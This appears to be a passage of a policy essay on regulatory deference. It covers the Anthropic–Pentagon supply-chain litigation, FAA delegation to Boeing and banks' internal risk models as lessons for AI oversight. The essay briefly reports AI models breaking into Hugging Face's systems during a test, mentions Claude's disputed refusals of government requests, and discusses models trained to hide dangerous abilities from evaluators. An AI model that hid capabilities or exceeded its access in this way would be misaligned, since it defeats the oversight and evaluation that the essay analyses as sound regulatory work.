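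The judges gave more weight to the Pentagon's interest. Suspending the exclusion would have forced the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier during an ongoing conflict, and the judges cited Trump v. Hawaii for their reluctance to override its judgments on security. They deferred to the military on the harm from delay and left open whether Anthropic was dangerous. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic had pointed out that the Pentagon was requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. That weakens the claim of urgency, though a military can reasonably want a fixed end date.

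The judges also ordered both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. Much of the government's case depended on the answer. A reviewer inclined to defer can still ask a direct technical question like this one.

### The government's case

The government's reasoning came mainly from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic. He argued that AI models are opaque and easy to manipulate, and that a supplier who disapproved of an operation could disable its model or change its behaviour partway through. He argued that the military would therefore be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

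In Michael's account, the risk grew as the negotiations went on. Anthropic insisted on limits that went beyond the law. It wanted a say in operations, and he later explained that this referred to a suggestion that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. It used the talks for publicity. Finally, one of its executives questioned Claude's use in an active military operation, although Michael believed the existing contract clearly allowed it.

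In court, the government added that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. It also argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future version of Claude to reflect the company's moral views before delivering it. Ending the Pentagon's contracts would not be enough, the government said, because Claude could still reach the Pentagon through subcontractors.

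The government argued that assessing supply-chain risk was a predictive judgment within its special expertise, so judges should review it as deferentially as possible. It denied punishing Anthropic for its speech, saying it would have assessed the same risk if the company had refused the contract term in silence. It also argued that the continuing negotiations showed that criticism was not the reason. Finally, it said that Anthropic had a chance to ask for reconsideration afterwards and that any procedural mistakes were harmless.

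Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argued that the military faces real uncertainty if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Soldiers who plan around a tool need to know that it will work. This is a strong reason to choose another supplier, but not enough to declare the company a security risk. Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon could switch suppliers and had offered to help.

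### The California judgment

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, acknowledged that courts owe the government deference on security. But she ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and violated the statute.

The government gave the court little to defer to on the technology. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon is running it, and that the Pentagon and cloud providers test each new version before use. The government offered nothing to contradict this. On 17 March Michael warned the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but his next statement, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

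The government had also skipped required steps. The statute required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available and to explain to Congress which alternatives he had considered. He stated the conclusion without discussing any. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. It came instead from Michael, who oversees research and engineering and had negotiated with Anthropic over the contract. His memo is dated one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation.

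Lin also found that officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security three days before calling it a danger. On 4 March, the day after the formal finding, Michael emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Before the dispute, the Pentagon had vetted the company for 18 months and given it a top-secret clearance.

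Lin concluded that even with "maximum deference", the statute, which concerns adversaries and covert acts, did not cover Anthropic. The company had stated its limits openly, and nobody had identified a reason to think it would commit sabotage. She refused to pause her order for a week while the government considered its position. The government was likely to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

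### The D.C. Circuit's ruling in September

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the second statute in its ruling on the merits, also called *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as it needed.

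The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. The Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and its reasons, then given the company a fair chance to contest it. The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that it considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas had worried at the same hearing that the model might still behave unpredictably.

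The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference between the courts. A supplier that openly refuses a contract term is clearly a "person" but is hard to describe as an "adversary". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. If he is right, the court erred before it reached any question of expertise, because Loper Bright requires judges to interpret statutes themselves.

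The courts also read similar facts differently. The D.C. Circuit counted Claude's refusals as evidence of risk. Lin examined the CDC's complaint and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit saw the question about the military operation as a source of uncertainty, but Lin noted that Amodei had confirmed before the designation that the company had no objection.

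Lin looked for a risk of sabotage, while the D.C. Circuit considered whether Claude would do what the military needed, which is much easier to doubt. Developers generally train their models to refuse some requests, so under the D.C. Circuit's reading the law could reach almost any developer. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

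Anthropic has so far won under one statute and lost under the other. On 13 October it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case it lost, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, since the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

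### How a claim of superior knowledge loses deference

The Pentagon knows far more about war than a judge does, but its memo made claims about how Claude works, which Anthropic understood better. Expertise justifies deference only on the questions it covers. A developer could make the reverse mistake by assuming that its knowledge of a model extends to how a criminal group would use it, or how well a hospital could cope if the model failed.

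Timing also counted against the government. The short report in Trump v. Hawaii at least followed a review several agencies completed before the president acted, but Michael wrote his memo after Hegseth had announced the result. An expert who gives reasons for a decision already made may still be right, but there is little sign that the expertise influenced the decision. A regulator can check for this by asking a developer when it wrote its risk assessment and when it set the release date.

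Perhaps the most useful test is whether people act as if they believe what they claim. It worked in Belmarsh and again in California, and it requires little technical knowledge. If a developer claims that its safeguards reliably stop a model from helping with cyberattacks, but forbids its own staff to run the model on the company's main network, the regulator should ask why. There may be a good answer, since people can be cautious about small risks. Officials can also disagree, so the White House's interest in Mythos does not prove that Hegseth's fear was insincere. But inconsistent conduct is a good reason to stop deferring until somebody explains it.

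A court may still defer despite these failings. The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion despite the same hurried start, relying largely on facts that Anthropic did not dispute. The law's definition of the risk can therefore matter more than the quality of the official's reasoning, because a vague definition lets a court uphold a weak assessment, whether it finds danger or safety.

Lin accepted Anthropic's technical evidence because the government had offered nothing against it, so this was not deference either. A court deciding a case without a trial normally accepts evidence that nobody contradicts. An AI regulator should not copy this rule, because if it has no tests of its own, almost everything a developer tells it will go uncontradicted.

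### When a developer cites secrecy or asks for trust

A developer may have good reasons to keep parts of a safety case secret. Publishing the details of a test on biological weapons could help somebody build such a weapon, and describing a model's safeguards could help people get around them. Sharing this material with more people also makes a leak more likely.

But these are reasons to limit who sees the evidence, not to withhold it from everyone outside the company. METR read an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage report. The British tribunal in Rehman can hear secret evidence in closed session, where security-cleared lawyers called special advocates represent the interests of a person who may not see it. A regulator could likewise have a small cleared team review the evidence, on the developer's premises if necessary. If a developer refuses even that, the regulator can decide without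 the secret material, as the Supreme Court did in the TikTok case. A developer that needs that material to show its system is safe would then fail to show it.

In Egan, the court left a difficult prediction to the experts, but the case helps developers less than that suggests, because the Navy was deciding whether to trust somebody else. A developer that wants to release a dangerous technology is in Thomas Egan's position, asking an authority to accept a risk, and in his case doubt counted against the applicant.

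In most of these security cases, the government also wanted judges to believe a warning, whereas a developer usually wants a regulator to believe a reassurance. Wrongly accepting a reassurance may allow irreversible harm, while the mistake of heeding a false warning may deprive people of a useful model. A developer that cites secrecy or trust should therefore have to meet at least the standard that Lin applied to the Pentagon, with a record made before the decision, the required steps completed and conduct consistent with the claim. The standard should probably be higher for a developer, since it has a product to sell and doesn't answer to voters.

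Anthropic risked losing a contract worth up to $200 million by saying that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. A company that risks money by admitting a weakness in its product is more credible than one that makes money by denying it, although Anthropic may also have gained customers from the publicity. A regulator could reasonably give such a warning considerable weight, while leaving the question of surveillance to legislators.

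A regulator that distrusts a developer also needs reasons. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, but not that it could treat public criticism as proof of a hidden threat. Thirty-eight people who work in AI told her court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about AI's risks. That would especially hurt regulators, because they depend on developers and their staff to admit what a model cannot safely do. A regulator that decides to examine a developer more closely should be able to point to a bad test result, a missing document or a broken commitment, and should give the developer a chance to answer.

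## The FAA and Boeing: safety work delegated, withdrawn and partly returned

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers make official safety findings on its behalf. This goes further than a judge's deference to the Pentagon, because the judge still makes the final ruling. Boeing lost part of this authority after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, and it got that part back in July 2026. The case shows how a regulator withdraws trust from a company and what the company can do to regain it.

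### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

An airliner's design needs a type certificate, its factory needs a production certificate, and each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before delivery. Federal law lets the FAA delegate the tests and inspections behind these certificates, and even the job of issuing them, to qualified private people. The FAA can take the work back at any time for any reason it considers appropriate, which helps keep the arrangement within the constitutional limits on private decision-making.

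At Boeing, the FAA delegates this work through its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme. The FAA authorises Boeing, which selects the employees who will represent the agency. They work in a unit that the FAA (2026) describes as an independent group within Boeing, but Boeing pays them.

The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), by a panel that the transportation secretary appointed after the crashes, describes two requirements for a type certificate. The manufacturer must show that its design meets the rules, and the FAA must find that it does. When the FAA delegates a finding, Boeing employees do both jobs, and sometimes the same person has done both. Dowling (2021), in *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process*, quotes the transportation department's inspector general on an engineer who designed a feature and then approved it for the FAA.

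The FAA still writes the rules, issues the type certificate and decides which findings to delegate. For the 737 MAX, it agreed with Boeing on 93 certification plans, at first keeping 58 and delegating 35. The split later shifted as the FAA's confidence in the design and in Boeing changed. The FAA also supervises the Boeing unit, though apparently with few people. A pilots' forum thread, *Inspector General report says Boeing shielded key 737 Max details from FAA*, gives figures of 42 FAA employees and 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated authority, or about 36 for each supervisor.

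### The software behind the crashes

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS used only one.

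If that sensor failed, Boeing expected the pilots to correct the problem, although most of them did not know that MCAS existed. Federal guidance assumed that they would react within four seconds. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee reported that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about this test, and no rule required it to.

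On 28 October 2018 the sensor on a Lion Air aircraft in Indonesia gave false readings, and MCAS began forcing the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew which switches would stop it. They landed safely, but the captain did not record that they had used the switches. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a faulty reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157.

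Boeing's assumption had some basis, since pilots could stop MCAS if they recognised the problem in time. But it was a prediction about people under stress, and the company had a test result that counted against it. A frontier developer makes a similar prediction when it relies on a human supervisor to notice an AI agent's mistake and step in. A regulator should ask whether the developer has tested this with real supervisors, and should request the results of all the trials, including the ones that went badly.

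### What the FAA did not know

Boeing was under pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo, which gave it a reason to present MCAS as a small change. According to the House Transportation Committee, a Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed in 2013 to a plan to avoid tougher certification requirements and extra pilot training by describing MCAS as part of an existing function. In 2016, one such representative raised concerns within Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly and about faulty sensor data, but did not pass them on to the FAA.

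Boeing also made MCAS considerably more powerful during development and did not submit the certification documents on that change, as AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reported. According to Courthouse News, the FAA's flight-test staff had heard about the changes, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft had not.

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General nevertheless concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. It also found that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Both findings can be true because the process left so much to Boeing. Gates (2021) reports in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the FAA relied on Boeing to say which changes were significant, and that Boeing did not flag MCAS.

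A reviewer who checked only that everyone had followed the agreed steps might therefore have approved the MAX. By Barrett and colleagues' standard, the FAA's deference was unwarranted, because the agency did not understand what MCAS contributed to the safety argument. A frontier developer could cause the same problem by describing a substantially new model as a minor update. The regulator should decide what counts as new, because that classification determines how closely it reviews the model.

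After the first crash, the FAA issued a directive that referred pilots to existing procedures, according to a U.S. House of Representatives (2019) hearing memo, and let the MAX keep flying. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already acted. A reviewer that plans to defer at first and step in later has to decide how much evidence of a problem is enough to step in.

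### Whether delegation was to blame

The Special Committee defended the system as effective. It pointed out that deaths on American airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. It also listed nearly 18,000 approvals that the FAA issued between 2013 and 2017. Experts told the committee that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft, instead of as a version of the 737, would not have made it safer.

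The fatality figures are weaker evidence than they look. Both MAX crashes happened in the 2019 fiscal year, but a rate for American airlines excludes them because the airlines were foreign. The first year in the comparison was also unusually bad, since two crashes in 1996, in Florida and off Long Island, killed 340 people. The experts the committee consulted came from across the industry, and many had a stake in the system. The committee also described its own review as collaborative and not meant to find fault.

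The workload is a better argument for delegation. More than half of the approvals were for making parts, and it would be wasteful for a federal engineer to check every one. But the workload does little to justify delegating findings about a new system that can overpower the pilots.

The House Transportation Committee concluded that the FAA had delegated too much, and that its managers had sometimes overruled their own experts on other Boeing designs at the company's request. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too many certification activities. The committee's Republican leaders put more emphasis on everyone having followed the process, and said the FAA and Boeing had to re-examine the assumptions behind it, AJOT reported.

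The inspector general's findings partly support both views. The FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in existing aircraft, and Boeing's arrangements did not give its unit enough independence. More direct FAA involvement might not have caught the mistaken assumption that pilots would react within four seconds, because federal guidance contained it too. But it would have given the agency's engineers a better chance of learning how powerful MCAS had become.

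Delegation therefore seems safest for familiar, frequent work, where the regulator already knows what a good result looks like. Release decisions about frontier models are neither familiar nor frequent, so the FAA's best argument for delegating does not apply well to AI.

### What the FAA and Congress took back

In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. Boeing kept its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), so it could still be allowed to make findings about designs, even though the crashes came from a design flaw that inspecting individual aircraft would not have revealed.

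Congress tightened oversight of design work in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now check the assumptions about human behavior before it delegates a finding on a critical design feature. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including about systems that can move the flight controls without the pilot. The FAA must approve new members of a manufacturer's ODA unit, and it can impose larger fines on companies that put undue pressure on unit members. According to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, Boeing had settled two cases involving such pressure for $1.21 million, a very small sum for a company of its size.

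Boeing still influenced the FAA when the agency did more of the work itself. While the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, it ran simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests. A regulator that reruns a developer's test should therefore control who is in the room and what the participants hear beforehand.

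In January 2024 a panel blew out of a new Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in mid-air. The aircraft had left Boeing's factory without four bolts meant to hold the panel in place, according to Oman Observer's *Boeing can increase 737 Max production*. Flying's *Boeing Allowed to Increase 737 Max Production* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, blamed Boeing's inadequate training and oversight.

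Boeing had lost the power to certify new MAX aircraft in 2019, so the FAA itself must have issued this aircraft's airworthiness certificate. By then, interior panels had probably hidden the place where the bolts should have been. Taking a task back from a company achieves little if the regulator inspects only after defects have been covered up by later assembly work.

The FAA responded by limiting how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) describes most of what followed.

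| Date | Who issues airworthiness certificates | Approved MAX production per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The FAA, for all new MAX aircraft | No cap |
| 2022 | The FAA, also for the larger 787, because of production faults | No cap |
| January 2024 | The FAA | 38 |
| September 2025 | Boeing and the FAA in alternating weeks, for some aircraft | 38 |
| October 2025 | The same | 42 |
| May 2026 | The same | 47 |
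| July 2026 | Boeing, for all new MAX and 787 aircraft | 47 |

### The evidence that restored Boeing's authority

Because Boeing's staff and FAA inspectors issued certificates in alternating weeks, the FAA could compare the results. If Boeing's staff had been more lenient, production quality should have differed in their weeks. Over eight months, the FAA saw comparable quality whoever issued the certificates, and it returned the authority in full from 20 July 2026.

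This trial gives better evidence than a promise to improve, but Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was watching. The FAA's announcement gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how close the "comparable" results were. The trial was also too small to detect rare faults. At about 40 aircraft a month, Boeing would have certified at most roughly 160 of its 737s in eight months of alternating weeks. If one aircraft in a thousand had a fault as serious as missing bolts, there would be about an 85% chance that none of the 160 had one (0.999^160).

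For AI, alternating would tell a regulator even less, because releases are so rare. A regulator could instead plant faults. It might give the developer's evaluators several models, some trained to hide a dangerous ability, and count how many of those the evaluators caught. This would produce results in weeks, without waiting for a real failure, although models trained to hide an ability may be easier or harder to catch than models that learn to do so by themselves.

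The FAA's evidence also concerned manufacturing, whereas the crashes in 2018 and 2019 followed from a bad judgment about a design. The agency did not treat evidence about manufacturing as proof of sound design judgment. The July decision covers certificates for individual aircraft, not approval of new designs, as Airways points out. The FAA approved the MAX 10, the largest version, on 20 October 2026 after extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026). Restoring trust one task at a time, with evidence about that task, is a sensible model for AI. A developer that has reported its incidents promptly for a year has earned some trust in its reporting, but not in its judgment of whether a model could help to build a weapon.

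The FAA also said it returned the work so that inspectors who no longer sign certificates can spend more time earlier in production. This is persuasive, because the missing bolts should have been noticed at that stage. Bryan Bedford, who heads the FAA, told Reuters that the goal was to be "more collaborative" with Boeing without softening the requirements. House investigators had complained that the agency was too close to the company, so this could be progress or the start of a return to that relationship.

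### Production caps as a sanction

Reuters called the production cap unprecedented (Catchpole and Shepardson, *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*, 2026). Such a cap has several advantages for a regulator. The FAA did not have to prove that any particular aircraft was unsafe. The cap cost Boeing sales every month until the company improved, and it slowed the factory while mistakes were the problem. The FAA could also loosen the cap gradually, so it never had to choose between trusting Boeing completely and not trusting it at all.

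Bank regulators use numerical triggers for some decisions of this kind, but the FAA relied more on judgment. Fortune (2025) reported that before the FAA allowed Boeing to build 42 aircraft a month, its inspectors reviewed the production lines and Boeing worked to performance goals it had set with the agency. Boeing's judgment has also regained some weight here, because the company now uses its own safety risk assessment to decide when it is ready for the next increase, which the FAA then reviews.

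By late 2026 the cap was no longer Boeing's main constraint. Boeing delivered 367 of its 737s in the first nine months of the year, about 41 a month, and did not expect to show that it could sustain 47 a month until 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Boeing Delays Stable 737 Output at 47 a Month Into 2027* (2026). In November the FAA added a new 737 assembly line in Everett, Washington, to Boeing's production certificate. Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from the line or speed up production, according to Johnsson and Ostrower's *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (2026).

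An AI regulator could similarly limit how many customers may use a model, or how much computing power the developer may use to run it, and raise the limit as evidence accumulates. This would work well against harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice. It would do much less to prevent harms that a single copy of a model can cause. A cap on customers would not have stopped OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face's systems during a test. To prevent a similar break-in, a regulator would have to set conditions on how developers test models before release.

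## Bank regulators and banks' own risk models

Bank regulators, unlike the FAA, have a formula that helps them decide how far to trust a company's judgment. They let large banks use their own models to work out how much capital they need. Capital is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before they reach depositors or taxpayers. Regulators then count how often a bank loses more than its model predicted. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes the international standards, and each country puts them into its own law.

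### Why regulators accepted banks' models

The first Basel standard, in 1988, sorted assets into a few groups with a fixed capital requirement for each. Nearly every corporate loan required the same capital, so a bank could earn more interest by lending to a riskier company without holding more capital. Matching capital requirements more closely to risk required information that banks had and regulators lacked.

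In 1993 the Basel Committee proposed a standard formula for market risk, the risk of losing money when the prices of assets such as shares, bonds and currencies move. Banks asked to use their own models instead. The Committee agreed, and the change took effect by the end of 1997. A second standard, Basel II, allowed banks to use their own models for loans as well from 2007.

A bank needs its supervisor's explicit approval to use a model in this way. Under the current rules for trading, set out in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the supervisor must be satisfied that the bank has enough skilled staff and that its model has a record of reasonable accuracy. The people who run the model must be independent of the traders, and a separate unit must validate it at least once a year. The bank needs fresh approval before any significant change. Supervisors can also withdraw permission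 from one trading desk while leaving it in place for the others.

The model that sets a bank's capital requirement must share its core design with the one the bank uses to manage its own risks. This makes it harder for the bank to give the regulator a model that understates its risks while its traders use a realistic one. An AI regulator could similarly ask whether a developer's own managers rely on the tests in its safety case.

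### Counting the days when the model was wrong

A bank's trading model estimates the 99% one-day value at risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Under the 1996 rules, a bank scaled this figure up to a ten-day period and held at least three times the result in capital. An estimate of $20 million for one day became about $63 million over ten days, so the bank needed about $190 million of capital.

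To check the model, the bank counts the exceptions every quarter, meaning the days in the last 250 trading days (about a year) on which it lost more than the estimate. A sound model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) divides the counts into three zones. The last two columns of the table give the chance of each count for a sound model and for one that is wrong twice as often as it should be.

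| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Capital multiplier | Sound model (wrong 1% of days) | Weak model (wrong 2% of days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 6.7% | 17.7% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 2.7% | 14.8% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

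These chances come from the binomial distribution, which assumes each day is independent of the others. The chance of exactly k exceptions with a sound model is C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250−k), where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The chances of 0 to 4 exceptions add up to 89.2%, so a sound model falls outside the green zone about 11% of the time by chance.

That error is a false alarm. The test can also miss a weak model, and the one in the table stays in the green zone 44% of the time. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the yellow zone started at seven exceptions, false alarms would fall to 1.4%, but the weak model would stay green 76% of the time.

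The Committee varied the response with the strength of the evidence. In the yellow zone, the supervisor presumes that the multiplier should rise, but the bank can try to show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the increase is close to automatic, and the bank must start improving the model at once. In both zones, the supervisor can act without proving that the model is bad, which matters when the bank understands the model better than anyone else.

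The penalties are mild, however. The Committee chose them to bring a weak model roughly back up to the 99% standard. Suppose a bank deliberately reports a figure that its losses will exceed on 2% of days. If its profits and losses follow a normal distribution, that figure is about 12% too low. Averaged over the outcomes in the table, including penalties, the bank would hold about 4% less capital than an honest one. It would also benefit immediately, while any penalty would come later. The formula alone therefore slightly rewards cheating, although a suspicious supervisor could do worse to the bank than raise the multiplier.

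### Evidence that banks understated their risks

Banks seem to have responded to this incentive. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected the trading-loss estimates and exceptions that 16 large American, Canadian and European banks disclosed between 2002 and 2013. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher estimate, and its losses should still exceed that estimate on one day in a hundred. A rise in exceptions therefore suggests the estimate was too low for the risk the bank was taking.

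They found that exceptions rose after a bank's equity fell, when extra capital is hardest to raise. A drop of one standard deviation in equity led to 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. The comparison controlled for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them.

A bank's model might also happen to get worse just as the bank runs short of money. To address this possibility, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the line between green and yellow. A bank just inside green has a strong reason to avoid another exception, while one already in yellow has less to lose. Banks just over the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as those just inside green. This supports the incentive explanation if model quality does not change sharply at the line, which is plausible, although 16 banks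 is a small sample.

The evidence on loans is even better, because two banks often lend to the same company. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses German central-bank records of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of 1,603 banks, 45 large ones adopted the model-based approach, and supervisors approved their models one loan portfolio at a time. So for several years, one bank's estimate of a company's chance of default could affect that bank's capital, while another bank's estimate for the same company did not.

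Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default within a year, but the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29% lower. If the banks had used actual default rates instead of their estimates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. They also charged higher interest on loans under the model-based approach, so they probably knew the loans were risky.

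All these models had passed a supervisor's examination, and banks had to show that they had used them internally for at least three years. Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud. A bank's estimate did not change significantly when an existing loan moved to the new approach, but the problem was worse among loans made after the reform. The models apparently became less accurate once banks had a reason to find loans that scored well. An AI developer could get the same result without lying, by adjusting a model until it passes the tests that the regulator is known to check.

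Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in the United States. Because several banks often share one large loan there, they could compare 15 banks' estimates for the same borrowers between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, and the gap between banks' estimates of the chance of default reached one percentage point. The link with capital was concentrated in loans to privately held companies, about which outsiders know less.

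The American study did not compare banks' risk estimates with later defaults, so it mostly shows that the estimates differed from one another in ways that suited the banks. The German study did make that comparison, and together the two studies are strong evidence that the banks' understatement of risk was not just bad luck in the financial crisis.

Comparing several banks' risk estimates for the same loan is a useful check. An AI regulator could similarly ask evaluators from several companies to assess the same AI model separately. But Plosser and Santos warn that banks that know about such comparisons may report what they expect the others to report.

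### The floor under banks' models

In 2017 the Basel Committee limited how much a bank can lower its capital requirements by using its own risk models. These requirements are a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. Under the new floor, a bank's total must be at least 72.5% of what the standard formulas would give. If the formulas give €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion.

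The floor limits the damage from an understated risk even if nobody detects the error. But it also brings back part of the problem that models were meant to solve, because once a bank is at the floor, replacing a risky corporate loan with a safer one may no longer reduce its capital requirement.

The European Union began phasing in the Basel floor in January 2025. American regulators proposed a different solution in March 2026. The largest American banks now calculate their capital in two ways, one of which uses their own models. The proposal would leave a single, largely standardised formula, according to Covington's *Banking agencies propose wide ranging capital reforms* (2026). Banks could no longer use their own models for loans or for operational risks such as fraud, but they could still use them for market risk. The proposal rejects the Basel floor for market risk, according to Mondaq's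 *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*.

An earlier American plan failed because Congress, the banks and some Federal Reserve governors opposed it, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). The Federal Reserve (2026) estimates that the new plan would slightly reduce the total capital in the banking system, so taking models away from banks need not mean stricter requirements. Schroeder (2026) reported in *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year* that Michelle Bowman, who leads supervision at the Federal Reserve, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year.

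Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, go further and recommend simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets however risky they are.

An AI regulator could copy the floor by requiring some safeguards, such as protection against theft of the model's weights, for every model above a certain level of ability. A developer's own assessment could add to these safeguards but could not remove them. The regulator would still have to decide which models are above that level, preferably with tests that the developer does not control.

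### Why the test fails for rare disasters

Backtesting works because a trading model makes about 250 predictions a year and some of them should fail. When an AI developer says that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the absence of one is only weak evidence for the claim, because a disaster probably wouldn't have happened even if the developer had underestimated the risk.

Suppose a disaster has probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that none occurs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a disaster, a regulator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/n.

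This is a weak result even for banks, and a much weaker one for AI. A year without exceptions shows only that the true rate is below about 1.2%, which does not quite establish that the model meets its 1% target. A developer that had released 50 models without a disaster would have shown only that the risk per release was below about 6%. Confirming the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, one in ten million per year, would take 30 million years without a disaster.

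Counting conversations instead of releases gives a much larger sample, but it doesn't solve the problem. A billion conversations without a disaster are still compatible with a rate of three disasters per billion. The conversations also aren't independent, since every copy of a model has the same flaws. Banks have a similar problem, and the Basel Committee accepted that a sudden change in markets could produce many exceptions with a single cause.

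A good record is also weak evidence of how a risk model will perform under new conditions. The banks that Begley and colleagues studied averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter from 2002 to 2006, far fewer than the 0.63 expected from a sound model. From 2007 to 2009, during the financial crisis, they averaged 1.52. A supervisor who relaxed oversight in 2006 because of the earlier record would have done so just before the crisis.

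The bank scheme also assumes that the supervisor can learn from failures. A bank that loses more than it predicted usually survives, because it holds capital worth several times the predicted loss, and the supervisor can then require it to hold more. There is no comparable reserve for a disaster that kills many people.

### What a regulator could count instead

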